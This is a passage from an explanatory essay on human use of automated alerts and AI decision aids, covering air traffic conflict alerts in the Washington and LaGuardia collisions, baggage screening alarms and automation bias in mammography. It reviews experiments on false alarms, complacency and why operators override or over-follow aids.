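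The alert was also a small part of what went wrong. In its statement of probable cause, the board blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach, for failing to review the route and the available data, and for failing to act on recommendations to reduce the danger (AIN, 2026). It also blamed the air traffic system for relying too heavily on visual separation. A helicopter flying over the eastern shoreline at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a jet landing on the runway in use that night. FAA data from January 2018 to February 2025 show 348 occasions on which an airplane and a helicopter on the local routes came within 500 feet of each other. Controllers had proposed moving the route after a near collision in 2013.

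That night, one controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, although the tower had enough staff to separate the jobs. Poor radio reception kept the helicopter crew from hearing that the jet was circling to a different runway. City lights made it hard for each crew to see the other aircraft. The Army had no program for monitoring its helicopters' flight data and did not know that they routinely exceeded the route's altitude limits.

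### Whether anticipation explains both results

The NTSB's Washington analysis quotes a warning by Allendoerfer and colleagues that many nuisance alerts may desensitize controllers. In their 2009 study, Wickens and colleagues looked for such an effect and found none. The warning and the finding can both follow from the way controllers anticipate trouble, though they seem to conflict.

A controller has normally seen a conflict coming and started carrying out a plan to resolve it before the alert sounds. The controller can usually dismiss the alert safely because the plan is working. This would explain why, in the data from cruising airspace, controllers left many alerts unanswered but neglected no dangers. In Washington the controller also had a plan, which was for the helicopter pilot to see the jet and avoid it. The same plan had worked many times. This time the pilot had probably not identified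 the right aircraft, but the alert sounded exactly as it does when a plan is working.

If this is right, an alert is most valuable when the controller has noticed a conflict but wrongly believes it is under control. Such cases would hardly change response times averaged over hundreds of alerts. The two settings also differ in ways that could matter. Aircraft at cruising altitude fly miles apart, and their controllers have minutes to confirm that a plan is working. Near Washington, helicopters and jets passed within hundreds of feet of each other by design, and the controller could not see what the pilot saw.

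The explanation does not apply to the screeners. They do not see a bag until its image appears, so they can't act in advance. When they ignored a true alarm on a difficult target, they had no plan in place to deal with the bomb, so they missed it.

### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Meyer proposed that compliance with alarms and reliance on silence are independent, in which case false alarms should weaken only compliance and misses should weaken only reliance. But in the experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, described earlier, false alarms weakened both, and the researchers concluded that false alarms hurt performance more than misses did. If they are right, lowering the threshold to avoid misses does harm in two ways, because operators then ignore more alarms and also keep watching when the aid is silent.

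Manzey and colleagues also count a 2009 paper by Rice and a 2013 study that Meyer co-wrote as evidence against Meyer's original view, but their own results favor it. In their first experiment, the students in three groups left nearly all unflagged containers alone, whether 10, 30 or 50 percent of the alarms were true. False alarms had made the students much less likely to act on an alarm, but they still trusted the system when it gave none.

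In the second experiment, where students could check, misses had a surprisingly strong effect. Students checked unflagged containers significantly more often when silence was correct 93 percent of the time than when it was correct 98 percent of the time. False alarms can't explain this, because a larger share of alarms were true in the 93 percent group. Manzey and colleagues suggest that even a few misses may reduce trust in silence more than false alarms reduce compliance.

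The studies measured different things, which may account for some of the disagreement. Dixon and colleagues used tracking scores, which could reflect even a brief glance at the gauge. Manzey and colleagues recorded only deliberate actions, and their first experiment had no gauge. They also changed the share of true alarms by changing how common faults were, which altered how reliably silence meant that there was no fault. Neither study shows whether false alarms or misses do more harm at work, where the harm also depends on how serious each error's consequences are and whether anyone else can catch it. The operator at least has something to examine after a false alarm, but gets no prompt after a miss.

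### Grading the alarm

A yes-or-no alarm doesn't show how strong the aid's evidence is. A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, shows it in steps, such as "danger" and "possible danger". Suppose the invented baggage aid from the first section, with 100 dangerous bags among 10,000, used a graded alarm. Its threshold for "danger" is so high that only 1 percent of harmless bags reach it, and it marks the other flagged bags "possible danger". With the same *d′*, the result would be roughly as follows.

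| Grade | True alarms | False alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 59 | 99 | 37% |
| Possible danger | 31 | 891 | 3% |
| Single alarm without grades | 90 | 990 | 8% |

The aid's strongest alarms are now true more than a third of the time instead of one time in twelve, although the aid is no more sensitive than before. Screeners therefore have much more reason to take those alarms seriously. But the second row contains about a third of the dangerous bags that the aid catches, and screeners will miss those bags if they learn to ignore that grade of alarm.

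A small experiment on subway baggage screening, *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (2026), compared yes-or-no alarms with four grades of advice from "safe" to "danger". The aid was 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable. With yes-or-no alarms, participants' ability to tell dangerous bags from safe ones (*d′*) rose steadily with the aid's reliability. With graded alarms, it rose between 70 and 80 percent but fell at 90. The paper suggests that when an aid is nearly always right, ambiguous intermediate grades give people needless decisions to make. It recommends graded alarms for less reliable aids and simpler ones for the most reliable.

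That advice needs much stronger evidence. The analysis covered 18 people, six at each level of reliability, so one or two unusual participants could have produced the drop at 90 percent. The experimenters also put a target in 30 percent of the images. If the aid's miss rate and false-alarm rate were equal, about 79 percent of its alarms would have been true at 90 percent reliability. With a target in 1 percent of images, only 8 percent of the same aid's alarms would be true. By the paper's own reasoning, an operator whose alarms are usually false might benefit from grades after all. Relatedly, Hügli and colleagues argue that *d′* and positive predictive value describe an aid better than its accuracy alone.

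Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed in 2007 that air traffic control alerts should become more conspicuous as a conflict becomes more urgent. The NTSB made a similar recommendation after the Washington collision, 18 years later. An FAA manager told investigators that software improvements could already give alerts different colors or sounds depending on which of the three algorithms had raised them. But which algorithm reacts first is not necessarily a good measure of how serious the conflict is.

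To be useful, the top grade of alert would have to be rare enough to stand out. On the Washington helicopter routes, airplanes and helicopters came within 1,000 feet of each other about 66 times a month, or twice a day. An alert reserved for aircraft on course to pass that close could be far less frequent than the ordinary one. It would have to sound before the aircraft were that close, though, so it would sometimes sound for aircraft that were about to turn away. In September 2026 the NTSB said the FAA's responses to 11 of the 33 recommendations it had made to the agency after the collision were unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*).

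### Instructions and suppression

When fewer than half of an aid's alarms are true, Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond. At the prevalence CASRA estimates for real checkpoints, every aid in its newsletter would fall below that level. The simplest instruction is to search every flagged bag, as most countries already require, but that ignores what the screener sees. A more selective rule might let screeners clear a flagged bag only after identifying the object that triggered the alarm.

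Another approach is to sound fewer alarms. Allendoerfer and colleagues suggest letting controllers snooze an alert, so that it returns if the situation gets worse. In Washington, a controller could have snoozed an alert about two aircraft under visual separation and heard it again when they kept converging. The researchers also recommend measuring how long controllers and pilots need to respond, and using that to set how far ahead the software predicts.

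Suppressing alarms altogether is riskier. The jet's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, warned its crew of nearby traffic about 20 seconds before the collision, but their training told them not to maneuver on that warning alone. TCAS gave no instruction to climb or descend because its designers had blocked such instructions below 900 feet on descending aircraft, partly to avoid nuisance alerts near airports. The investigators concluded that the crew would probably have followed an instruction, and that doing so might have prevented the collision. According to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), a system that also received position broadcasts from other aircraft could have alerted the crew 59 seconds before impact.

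## How operators come to share the aid's mistakes

Operators learn to doubt an aid that often gives false alarms, but after a long run of correct output they come to trust it, and may then miss what it misses and accept what it gets wrong. Researchers call this complacency or automation bias. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes call for. Automation bias means giving an aid's output more weight than the evidence warrants and doing less of one's own checking as a result.

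Controllers are complacent when they scan the radar display less carefully because the conflict alert usually catches everything. This does no harm until the alert fails. Radiologists show automation bias when they accept the software's rating of a tumor even though the image contradicts it. The terms overlap when an aid fails to flag a real danger and the operator misses it too. Some researchers would call that complacency, and others would call it an omission error caused by automation bias.

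### Attention as the common cause

The idea of complacency comes from experiments in which people supervised a machine while doing something else. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched the engines and corrected faults. The volunteers were supposed to step in when the system occasionally failed to correct one. They caught about a third of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about 82 percent when it alternated between high and low. People whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all the failures.

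The classic evidence for automation bias is the experiment with 80 students described earlier, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. The students followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions, even though gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted the aid.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argued that complacency and automation bias both result from how people divide their attention. An operator with several tasks gives less attention to one that a reliable aid is already handling. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the operator may check it even less often. When the aid does make a mistake, the operator has not seen the information that would have exposed it. They concluded that both problems affect experts as well as novices, and that practice and instructions do not reliably prevent them.

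In a simulation of busy airspace, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found that an aid that predicted conflicts helped air traffic controllers while it worked. When the aid missed a conflict, however, controllers were less likely to notice the conflict than when they had worked without the aid. Those who missed it had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it.

In later experiments by Manzey's group, some participants accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis even after opening the readings that contradicted it. Parasuraman and Manzey treat this as a lapse of attention too, because a person can look at a number without taking it in. But the person could equally have read the number correctly and decided that the aid was probably right. A better display might help someone who has not looked at the readings, but it would do little for someone who has looked and deferred to the aid.

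### Cancers the software missed

In 2004 Alberdi and colleagues reported that British mammogram readers using computer-aided detection found fewer of the cancers the software had left unmarked than a similar group reading the same films without it. That software was much weaker than today's, but a recent experiment with a commercial AI program also found a large drop in readers' detection of cancers the program missed.

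Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested 10 readers from England's national breast screening program, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers first examined 60 mammograms unaided while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they examined the same images with an AI tool that marked any area it scored 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The AI missed the cancer in 14 of the 40 women who had it and wrongly marked the mammograms of 14 of the 20 who did not.

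Reading alone, the median reader found 71 percent (10 of 14) of the cancers that the AI had missed. With the AI, the median reader found 39 percent (between five and six), a difference of 32 percentage points. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, calls the unaided readers' detection rate "32 percent higher", which understates the effect, because 71 is 82 percent higher than 39.

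The AI's false marks did not mislead readers in the same way. Among the 14 healthy women it had wrongly marked, the median reader correctly cleared 21 percent when reading alone and 39 percent with the AI. In one of these cases, shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers saw something suspicious when reading alone, but only two did with the AI, which had marked the image with scores of 10 and 35. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

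With the AI, readers recalled fewer women, both with and without cancer. Besides deferring to the AI on particular images, they may have raised their threshold for recall on every image in the second round. A Swedish experiment, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, similarly found that radiologists with AI support found 7 percent fewer of the cancers and correctly cleared 28 percent more of the women without cancer. Their average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds. In the English experiment, everyone read without the AI first, so remembering the images or getting used to the test could also have contributed to the changes.

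The change in readers' eye movements is too small to explain the missed cancers by itself. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second, compared with 0.47 without the AI. That is a fall of about 6 percent, while detection fell by nearly half. The fixation rate also covers the whole image, so it doesn't show whether readers looked at the tumor. Their search may have missed it, or they may have looked at it and found it less suspicious because the AI hadn't flagged it.

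Operators can look at less of an image without doing worse. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists. With AI support, the radiologists looked at a smaller part of the breast but spent longer on the areas that contained lesions, and they were better overall at telling cancers from healthy tissue. This shift in attention can help or harm, depending on whether the software points to the right place.

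Which effect is greater depends on how many cancers the AI misses. Suppose it misses 100 of every 1,000. If readers' detection of those fell from 71 to 39 percent, they would lose 32 cancers. To make up for this, the AI would have to help them find 32 more of the other 900, an improvement of 3.6 percentage points. If it missed 250, the loss would be 80 cancers and the necessary improvement 10.7 points. The English experiment could not measure this balance because the researchers had deliberately filled it with the AI's errors. On these 60 mammograms, the AI marked 65 percent of the women with cancer and 70 percent of those without, so its marks were no better than guessing. (Trials of whole screening programs, discussed later, measure the balance in practice.)

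According to AuntMinnie, the researchers recommend that vendors reduce the number of cancers their software misses without adding marks, because marks slow readers down. Median reading time was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more. Changing the threshold for marking can't do both, so the software itself has to improve.

### Advice that names the answer

An aid that gives a rating or a diagnosis can mislead an operator more directly than one that marks a spot. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image is. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the first 10 categories were all correct, to establish the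 system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

When the suggested category was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right one about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose the right category 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent. In RSNA's press release on the study, Dratsch called the effect on highly experienced radiologists surprising.

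These figures do not measure how often advice changed a radiologist's mind, because they compare good advice with bad advice and not with an unaided reading. Neighboring BI-RADS categories can be hard to tell apart, and doctors often disagree about them, but such borderline cases could not account for much of a gap as large as 60 percentage points.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans for aneurysms, weak bulges in the arteries of the brain, both with and without AI marks. The table shows this experiment's results for scans on which the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, alongside the results of Dratsch and colleagues.

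| | Least experienced | Moderately experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mammograms: correct category chosen** | | | |
| Suggestion right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Suggestion wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| **Brain scans: rated as showing no aneurysm** | | | |
| Without AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| With a false AI mark | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but it gave complete protection only with the brain scans, possibly partly because the false marks there pointed to harmless features that an experienced reader can recognize, such as an artery that widens where it branches. A wrong BI-RADS category may have no such clear sign of error. But each row of brain-scan results comes from only 30 readings per group, so one unusually skeptical expert could have made a large difference.

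In one experiment, asking radiologists for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice did little to stop them from following its mistakes. Pesapane and colleagues (2026) tested both orders with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. The researchers secretly moved 30 percent of the AI's ratings up or down by one category. Radiologists who saw an altered rating first followed it 36 percent of the time. When they judged the image first, they changed their minds toward the wrong rating in 34 percent of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Recording a first judgement does let researchers measure the harm from wrong advice.

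In a later round, the radiologists also saw heatmaps, colored overlays that show which parts of an image influenced the AI's rating. The two rates fell to 18 and 17 percent. A heatmap could help a radiologist notice that the AI was responding to harmless tissue. But this round always followed two readings of the same mammograms, so practice may explain some of the improvement. After statistical adjustment, the odds of following altered advice fell by 44 percent, which would reduce a rate of 36 percent to about 24 percent, rather than the observed 18.

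Language models can give doctors a full explanation along with a diagnosis. In a randomized trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians with at least 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each physician worked through six written cases with recommendations from the language model GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three recommendations. This group scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the group that received recommendations without inserted errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large.

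The trial suggests that general training in AI does not prevent automation bias, although it had no untrained group and so cannot show whether the training helped. It also compared faulty advice with good advice, so some of the gap may come from the good advice helping the control group. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, confident language may make wrong advice more persuasive, but the studies it covers had not tested this directly. A fair test would give one group a wrong diagnosis as a bare label and another group the same diagnosis with a well-written argument.

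### An alarm in the wrong place

In baggage screening, an alarm can make an operator miss a threat that the aid was not designed to find. For example, an aid that marks suspected explosives with a red frame may mark a harmless block of cheese while a knife lies at the other end of the bag. Researchers call a false alarm like this, in a bag that does contain a weapon, a miscue.

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 professional screeners at an international airport and analyzed the results of 99. Each screener had up to 15 seconds to examine each of 534 realistic color x-ray images, which contained 64 bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives. The simulated aid correctly framed 48 of the bombs and produced 32 wrong frames in every group, so the groups differed only in where the wrong frames appeared.

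| Group | Wrong frames on harmless bags | Wrong frames on bags with a gun | Wrong frames on bags with a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 |

Screeners in the two groups with miscues found fewer knives, by about 8 percentage points, although the group that received both kinds of error had half as many miscues. The aid had miscued only half of that group's knives, so the loss on those knives must have been about 16 points if the other half were unaffected. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners whose wrong frames were all miscues may have learned that a false frame meant they should look for something else, while those who received both kinds of error could not conclude this.

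Over-reliance on the aid is not an obvious explanation. Screeners rejected most of the wrong frames and rated their trust in the aid low, at about 3 on a scale of 1 to 7. The researchers argue that screeners could hardly have become complacent about an aid that was wrong in 32 of 80 alarms. A conspicuous red frame may draw attention away from a harder target, or screeners may feel finished with an image once they have dealt with the alarm. Screeners in the groups with miscues didn't respond any faster, which is some evidence against the second explanation. Eye tracking could show whether they looked at the knife.

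In the experiment, 24 percent of images contained a weapon. Weapons are much rarer at a real checkpoint, so the effect may be larger there. In an earlier experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005), students searching black-and-white images for knives missed most of the knives when the aid pointed elsewhere. But scanners with fewer false alarms also produce fewer miscues, and Huegli and colleagues expect newer CT machines to bring the false-alarm rate below 5 percent.

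The researchers recommend sending every flagged bag to secondary search while still having the screener examine the whole image. A screener who correctly dismissed the explosives alarm then couldn't clear the bag with the knife inside. The second officer would have to search the whole bag, because one who examined only the framed object could also miss the knife.

### The LaGuardia collision

The absence of an alarm can similarly mislead an operator who does not know what the aid can detect. On the night of March 22, 2026, a regional jet flying for Air Canada landed at LaGuardia Airport in New York and hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died. The control tower's ASDE-X, an aid that tracks traffic on the ground, gave no alert.

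According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), ASDE-X could not predict that the fire truck and the jet would collide because it could not establish a reliable track for the truck. The truck was one of seven emergency vehicles waiting together on a taxiway. None of them had a transponder, a device that transmits a vehicle's identity and position, so ASDE-X could detect them only by radar. Because the vehicles were close together, their radar targets kept merging and separating, and the display showed two targets instead of seven.

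The silence therefore meant only that ASDE-X had found no conflict among the aircraft and vehicles it was tracking. An aid with a 90 percent hit rate overall could still miss nearly every conflict involving a vehicle without a transponder, and its silence would then provide almost no reassurance about those vehicles. A controller needs to know the aid's hit rate for the kind of danger at hand, which can be far below the average.

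ASDE-X can also fail to alert when it is tracking everything correctly. In April 2024 a controller at Kennedy Airport in New York cleared a Swiss airliner for takeoff, and shortly afterward another controller cleared four jetliners to cross the same runway. According to NTSB's *Events occurred in New York City and Burbank, California*, there was no alert because the Swiss aircraft never reached the speed and acceleration at which the software classified an aircraft as departing. A different threshold could have produced an alert at Kennedy, but it would not have supplied the truck's position, which was the information missing at LaGuardia.

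Nothing in the preliminary report suggests that the LaGuardia controller relied on the absence of an ASDE-X alert. That absence is also unlikely to have reassured the controller when the controller let the truck cross, because the truck was still standing on the taxiway and wasn't moving toward the runway, so it gave the system nothing to alert on.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 33 seconds | Red lights at the runway entrance come on because the jet is approaching |
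| 20 seconds | The controller clears the truck and the vehicles behind it to cross |
| 17 seconds | The truck's crew repeats the clearance and starts moving |
| About 12 seconds | The controller first tells the truck to stop |
| 4 seconds | The controller tells it to stop again |
| 3 seconds | The red lights go out as the truck reaches the runway |

The controller recognized the danger within about eight seconds of giving the clearance, without an alert. An alert that began as soon as the truck moved would have come at most five seconds earlier. When the controller first told the truck to stop, it was about 400 feet from the runway and traveling at just over 11 miles per hour, so it probably still had room to stop. But the controller had just been talking to another aircraft, and the truck's turret operator heard "stop stop stop" without knowing whom it was for until he heard the truck's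 call sign. As in the Washington collision, the wording of the warning may have delayed the response more than the time taken to notice the danger.

Two days after the accident, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said investigators needed to do more work to determine whether an alert could have prevented it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In late August, ABC News' *FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision* (2026) reported that investigators had still not determined the cause. The FAA was seeking to dismiss two controllers over allegations that they had gone home about an hour early. Two others were in the tower at the time of the collision, one coordinating a response to another emergency and the other handling two radio frequencies.

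The red lights at the runway entrance correctly warned the truck's crew, but the truck drove past them with the controller's clearance. The lights use data from ASDE-X but need only the position of the approaching aircraft, so they worked even though ASDE-X had no track for the truck. They are designed to go out two or three seconds before the aircraft reaches each intersection, so that vehicles don't wait longer than necessary. A driver who took unlit lights during those seconds to mean that the runway was clear would enter just before the aircraft arrived.

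In May 2025 the FAA had urged airports with systems like LaGuardia's to fit transponders to their vehicles. Fortune (2026) reported that LaGuardia's emergency vehicles received them after the collision. Transponders should help ASDE-X miss fewer dangers. The absence of an alert will then be better evidence of safety, and controllers who notice this will have more reason to rely on the system, even for any vehicle that still lacks a transponder.

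### When checking less is not a mistake

Calling an operator complacent implies that they should have checked more. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, objected that most experiments offered no standard for how much checking was enough. Researchers had usually inferred complacency from missed failures. But a person with several displays can look at only one at a time, and should check each according to how often it fails and how serious its failures are. A display that is nearly always right needs checking only rarely. Someone who follows this policy perfectly will still miss a failure now and then, so a miss alone does not show that they monitored badly.

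On this view, the volunteers in the 1993 experiment who caught only a third of the failures may have divided their attention sensibly among three tasks. Volunteers caught more when reliability varied, but an operator who doesn't know how reliable a system is at the moment has good reason to check it more often. Moray later proposed the terms "skepticism" for checking too much and "eutactic behavior" for checking about the right amount.

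If 6.6 women in 1,000 have breast cancer, and an aid flags 90 percent of their mammograms and 10 percent of the others, about one in 1,360 unflagged mammograms shows a cancer the aid missed. Suppose also that a full reading takes eight seconds longer than a quick one, as in the Swedish experiment, and raises the chance of finding such a cancer from 39 to 71 percent, as in the English one. By this rough calculation, radiologists would have to spend about nine and a half extra hours on unflagged mammograms for each additional cancer they found. With these numbers, most people would probably think the time well spent and call the quick reading complacent.

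If the aid missed only 1 percent of cancers, the same calculation gives about 94 hours. Those hours might save more lives if radiologists spent them on the flagged images or on women waiting for a diagnosis. A quick glance that would be negligent with a less reliable aid could therefore be sensible with a better one. The figures combine two experiments that used different readers and unusually difficult sets of images, and they leave out the false alarms that a longer search may cause, so they illustrate only how the right amount of checking changes with the aid's reliability.

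Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tried to meet the objection by measuring directly how much people checked. They gave 24 engineering students an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system, and counted how many readings the students opened out of those needed to verify each diagnosis. The students opened too few, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. Students who had seen the aid fail during training checked more than those who had not. But the researchers counted anything short of complete verification as too little, which is a stricter standard than the one Moray and Inagaki had in mind. Opening every reading may be a mistake if the aid is rarely wrong and each reading takes time.

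The medical experiments also make it hard to tell whether relying too much on an aid is an error of judgement. In both mammography experiments with altered ratings, 30 percent of the advice was wrong, and nobody should follow such an aid without checking. But Dratsch's radiologists had just seen 10 correct ratings in a row and believed they were using a real product, which they could reasonably expect to be wrong much less often. Although they relied too much on the system they were given, their reliance may have been about right for such a product. To decide whether the radiologists misjudged the aid, researchers would need to know what error rate the radiologists expected and whether they relied on it less as the mistakes accumulated.

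Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, raises a similar problem in an editorial on the English study that Hall quotes. Doctors used to an AI that performs well may not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine makes it worse. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of images from its own population. Rare checking could still be sensible for the individual radiologist if someone else were measuring the aid's reliability.

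To test convincingly for complacency, researchers would first estimate how often the aid errs, how much harm an error does and how long a check takes, and use these to calculate how often operators should check. They would then track where operators look to measure how often they actually check, and compare the two rates. They would also have to vary the aid's reliability and the harm an error does, to see whether checking changes by the right amount. The experiments on stakes described earlier show that people tend to check more when an error would be worse, as they should, but not that they check enough.

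If eye tracking shows that a radiologist examined a visible tumor for several seconds and then dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, saving time cannot justify the dismissal, because the radiologist had already made the check. Whether dismissing the tumor was a mistake depends on how strong the evidence in the image was compared with the lack of a mark. Researchers could estimate that from how often similar tumors turned out to be cancer when the AI left them unmarked.

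Realistic error rates would be the hardest part to reproduce in an experiment, because an aid that fails once in a thousand cases will rarely fail in a 90-minute session. Airports could withhold or misplace the aid's frame on some of the test images they already show screeners, and compare what screeners find with and without it. Over months of normal work, this would show how often professionals repeat an aid's errors once they have learned how reliable it usually is.

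## Why operators override good advice

Operators can also err by keeping their own answer when the aid's is better. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) measured how much accuracy people lose this way. In the study, 113 adults recruited at an Australian university decided whether images made of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. In some blocks of trials, an aid gave its answer before each image appeared. The researchers told participants that the aid was right 93 percent of the time, and participants learned after every trial whether their own answer had been correct. They were right about 84 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the aid, but would have scored 93 percent by copying the aid's answers.

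### How well a person and an aid could do together

Always copying the aid isn't the best policy either, because the person and the aid make different mistakes. Suppose a person with a *d′* of 2 and an aid with a *d′* of 3 judge the same 1,000 such images, and their errors are unrelated. The person alone is right on 841 images and the aid on 933. They disagree on 204, of which the aid is right on 148 and the person on the other 56.

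Under the coin-flip rule, the person accepts any answer that they and the aid agree on and settles disagreements at random. The hit rate is then the average of the person's and the aid's, so pairing a good aid with a person whose hit rate is lower gives a worse result than using the aid alone.

The best rule, called optimal weighting, is to compare the strength of the evidence on each side. In two of the three experiments, the aid gave a rating with its answer, such as "Orange 2.14". For an aid with a *d′* of 3, that rating means odds of about 600 to 1 in favor of orange, so a person whose own impression favors blue by 20 to 1 should still answer orange. If the rating were only 0.4, the odds for orange would be about 3 to 1, and the same person should answer blue. With this rule, a person with a *d′* of 2 and the aid together reach a *d′* of √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6.

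| Rule | Times the person overrides the aid | Overrides that are right | Overrides that are wrong | Correct answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the aid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 933 |
| Coin flip | 102 | 28 | 74 | 887 |
| Optimal weighting | 53 | 42 | 11 | 964 |

An ideal operator still overrides this aid on about one image in 19 and is right in four out of five of those cases, while a person flipping coins overrides it twice as often and is usually wrong to do so.

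Bartlett and McCarley compared their participants' performance with the predictions of seven rules. The last column shows how far the participants' *d′* was above or below each prediction.

| Rule | How the two judgements combine | Participants' *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Weigh both sides' evidence, giving more weight to the better judge | 1.00 lower |
| Equal weighting | Weigh both sides' evidence equally | 0.92 lower |
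| Best two thresholds | Use the ideal threshold for each of the aid's two answers | 0.69 lower |
| Either one | Answer yes if the person or the aid does | 0.46 lower |
| Best decides | Leave every decision to the better judge | 0.29 lower |
| Probability matching | Side with the aid in 93 percent of disagreements | 0.11 lower |
| Coin flip | Settle disagreements at random | 0.27 higher |

Participants who saw the aid's ratings gained no more from the aid than those who saw only "orange" or "blue", although they could have used the ratings to tell when to override it. Awarding 5 points for a correct answer and deducting 5 for a wrong one did not clearly help either.

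Probability matching came closest to predicting the participants' *d′*, but they followed the aid much less often than that rule requires. Two other explanations fitted their answers about equally well. Participants may have deferred to the aid at random, each at their own rate, anywhere from never to always. Or they may have shifted their thresholds toward the aid's answer, but only about half as far as they should have. People also shift their thresholds too little when payoffs or prevalence change. Bartlett and McCarley favor the second explanation, which is also more hopeful because people who shift their thresholds too little still override the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong.

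People did worse on a more realistic task. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), participants searched colored x-ray images of bags for a knife, again with an aid that was right 93 percent of the time. Their performance came closest to the coin-flip rule, which gives 887 correct answers in the worked example rather than 964. Performance stayed about the same when the researchers changed how common knives were, how sure participants could be about the target and whether the aid's answer came before or after the image.

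Partly ignoring an aid's advice could become more harmful as aids improve. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were right 60, 85 or 96 percent of the time. The weakest aid did not improve performance, but even ideal use of it would have raised a person's sensitivity (*d′*) only from 2 to 2.06, compared with about 4.0 for the best aid. Participants came close to the ideal with the weak aid and fell furthest short of it with the strong ones.

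### Trust weighed against self-confidence

Screeners often dismiss alarms because most are false, but that cannot explain why people overrode an aid they knew to be right 93 percent of the time. They may have trusted the aid but trusted themselves more.

In experiments in the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had students run a simulated pasteurizing plant, controlling the pumps by hand or leaving them to automatic controllers. The students tended to use the automatic controllers when they trusted them more than their own manual control, and to take over when they didn't. This resembles the best-decides rule, except that the students compared their feelings of trust and confidence rather than measured sensitivity. Relying on these feelings leads people to the wrong choice if they underrate the aid or overrate themselves.

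People underrate good aids. In *Some cues are more equal than others* (2020), Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues had 120 psychology students search gray x-ray images for guns and knives. Students whose aid was right 91 percent of the time estimated its accuracy at about 71 percent on average. Those whose aid was right 72 percent of the time estimated about 62 percent. A student who thought the 91 percent aid was only 71 percent accurate, and who expected to be right on 80 percent of bags, would have seen good reason to override it, even though the aid was more accurate than the student.

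Operators may override good advice partly because they notice an aid's failures more than its successes. In an experiment with an aid that identified faults in a supervised system, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that the aid's failures changed people's trust more than its correct recommendations did. An aid that is right nine times in ten could therefore lose more trust from one error than it gains from several correct answers.

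Telling people about an aid sometimes makes them more willing to accept its advice. In Madhavan's *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, 40 American undergraduates looked for knives in 400 bag images, using an aid that was right 70 percent of the time in one half of the task and 90 percent in the other. Half of the students read how the developers had built the aid and what it did, along with a warning that it was new and had no established record. They trusted the aid more than the other students, who were told only that they would have one. When the aid was right 70 percent of the time, the informed students agreed with 74 percent of its "no target" messages, compared with 63 percent for the others.

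But Chavaillaz and colleagues gave half of their students an explanation of why the aid might mistake a harmless object for a weapon, and it raised neither trust nor performance. It only slowed them down, from 1.37 to 1.59 seconds on bags that contained a weapon. Bartlett and McCarley's participants were told exactly how reliable their aid was and still underused it. People can know that an aid is usually right and still not know whether to follow it when its answer is orange and the image looks blue.

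### Mistakes a person would not have made

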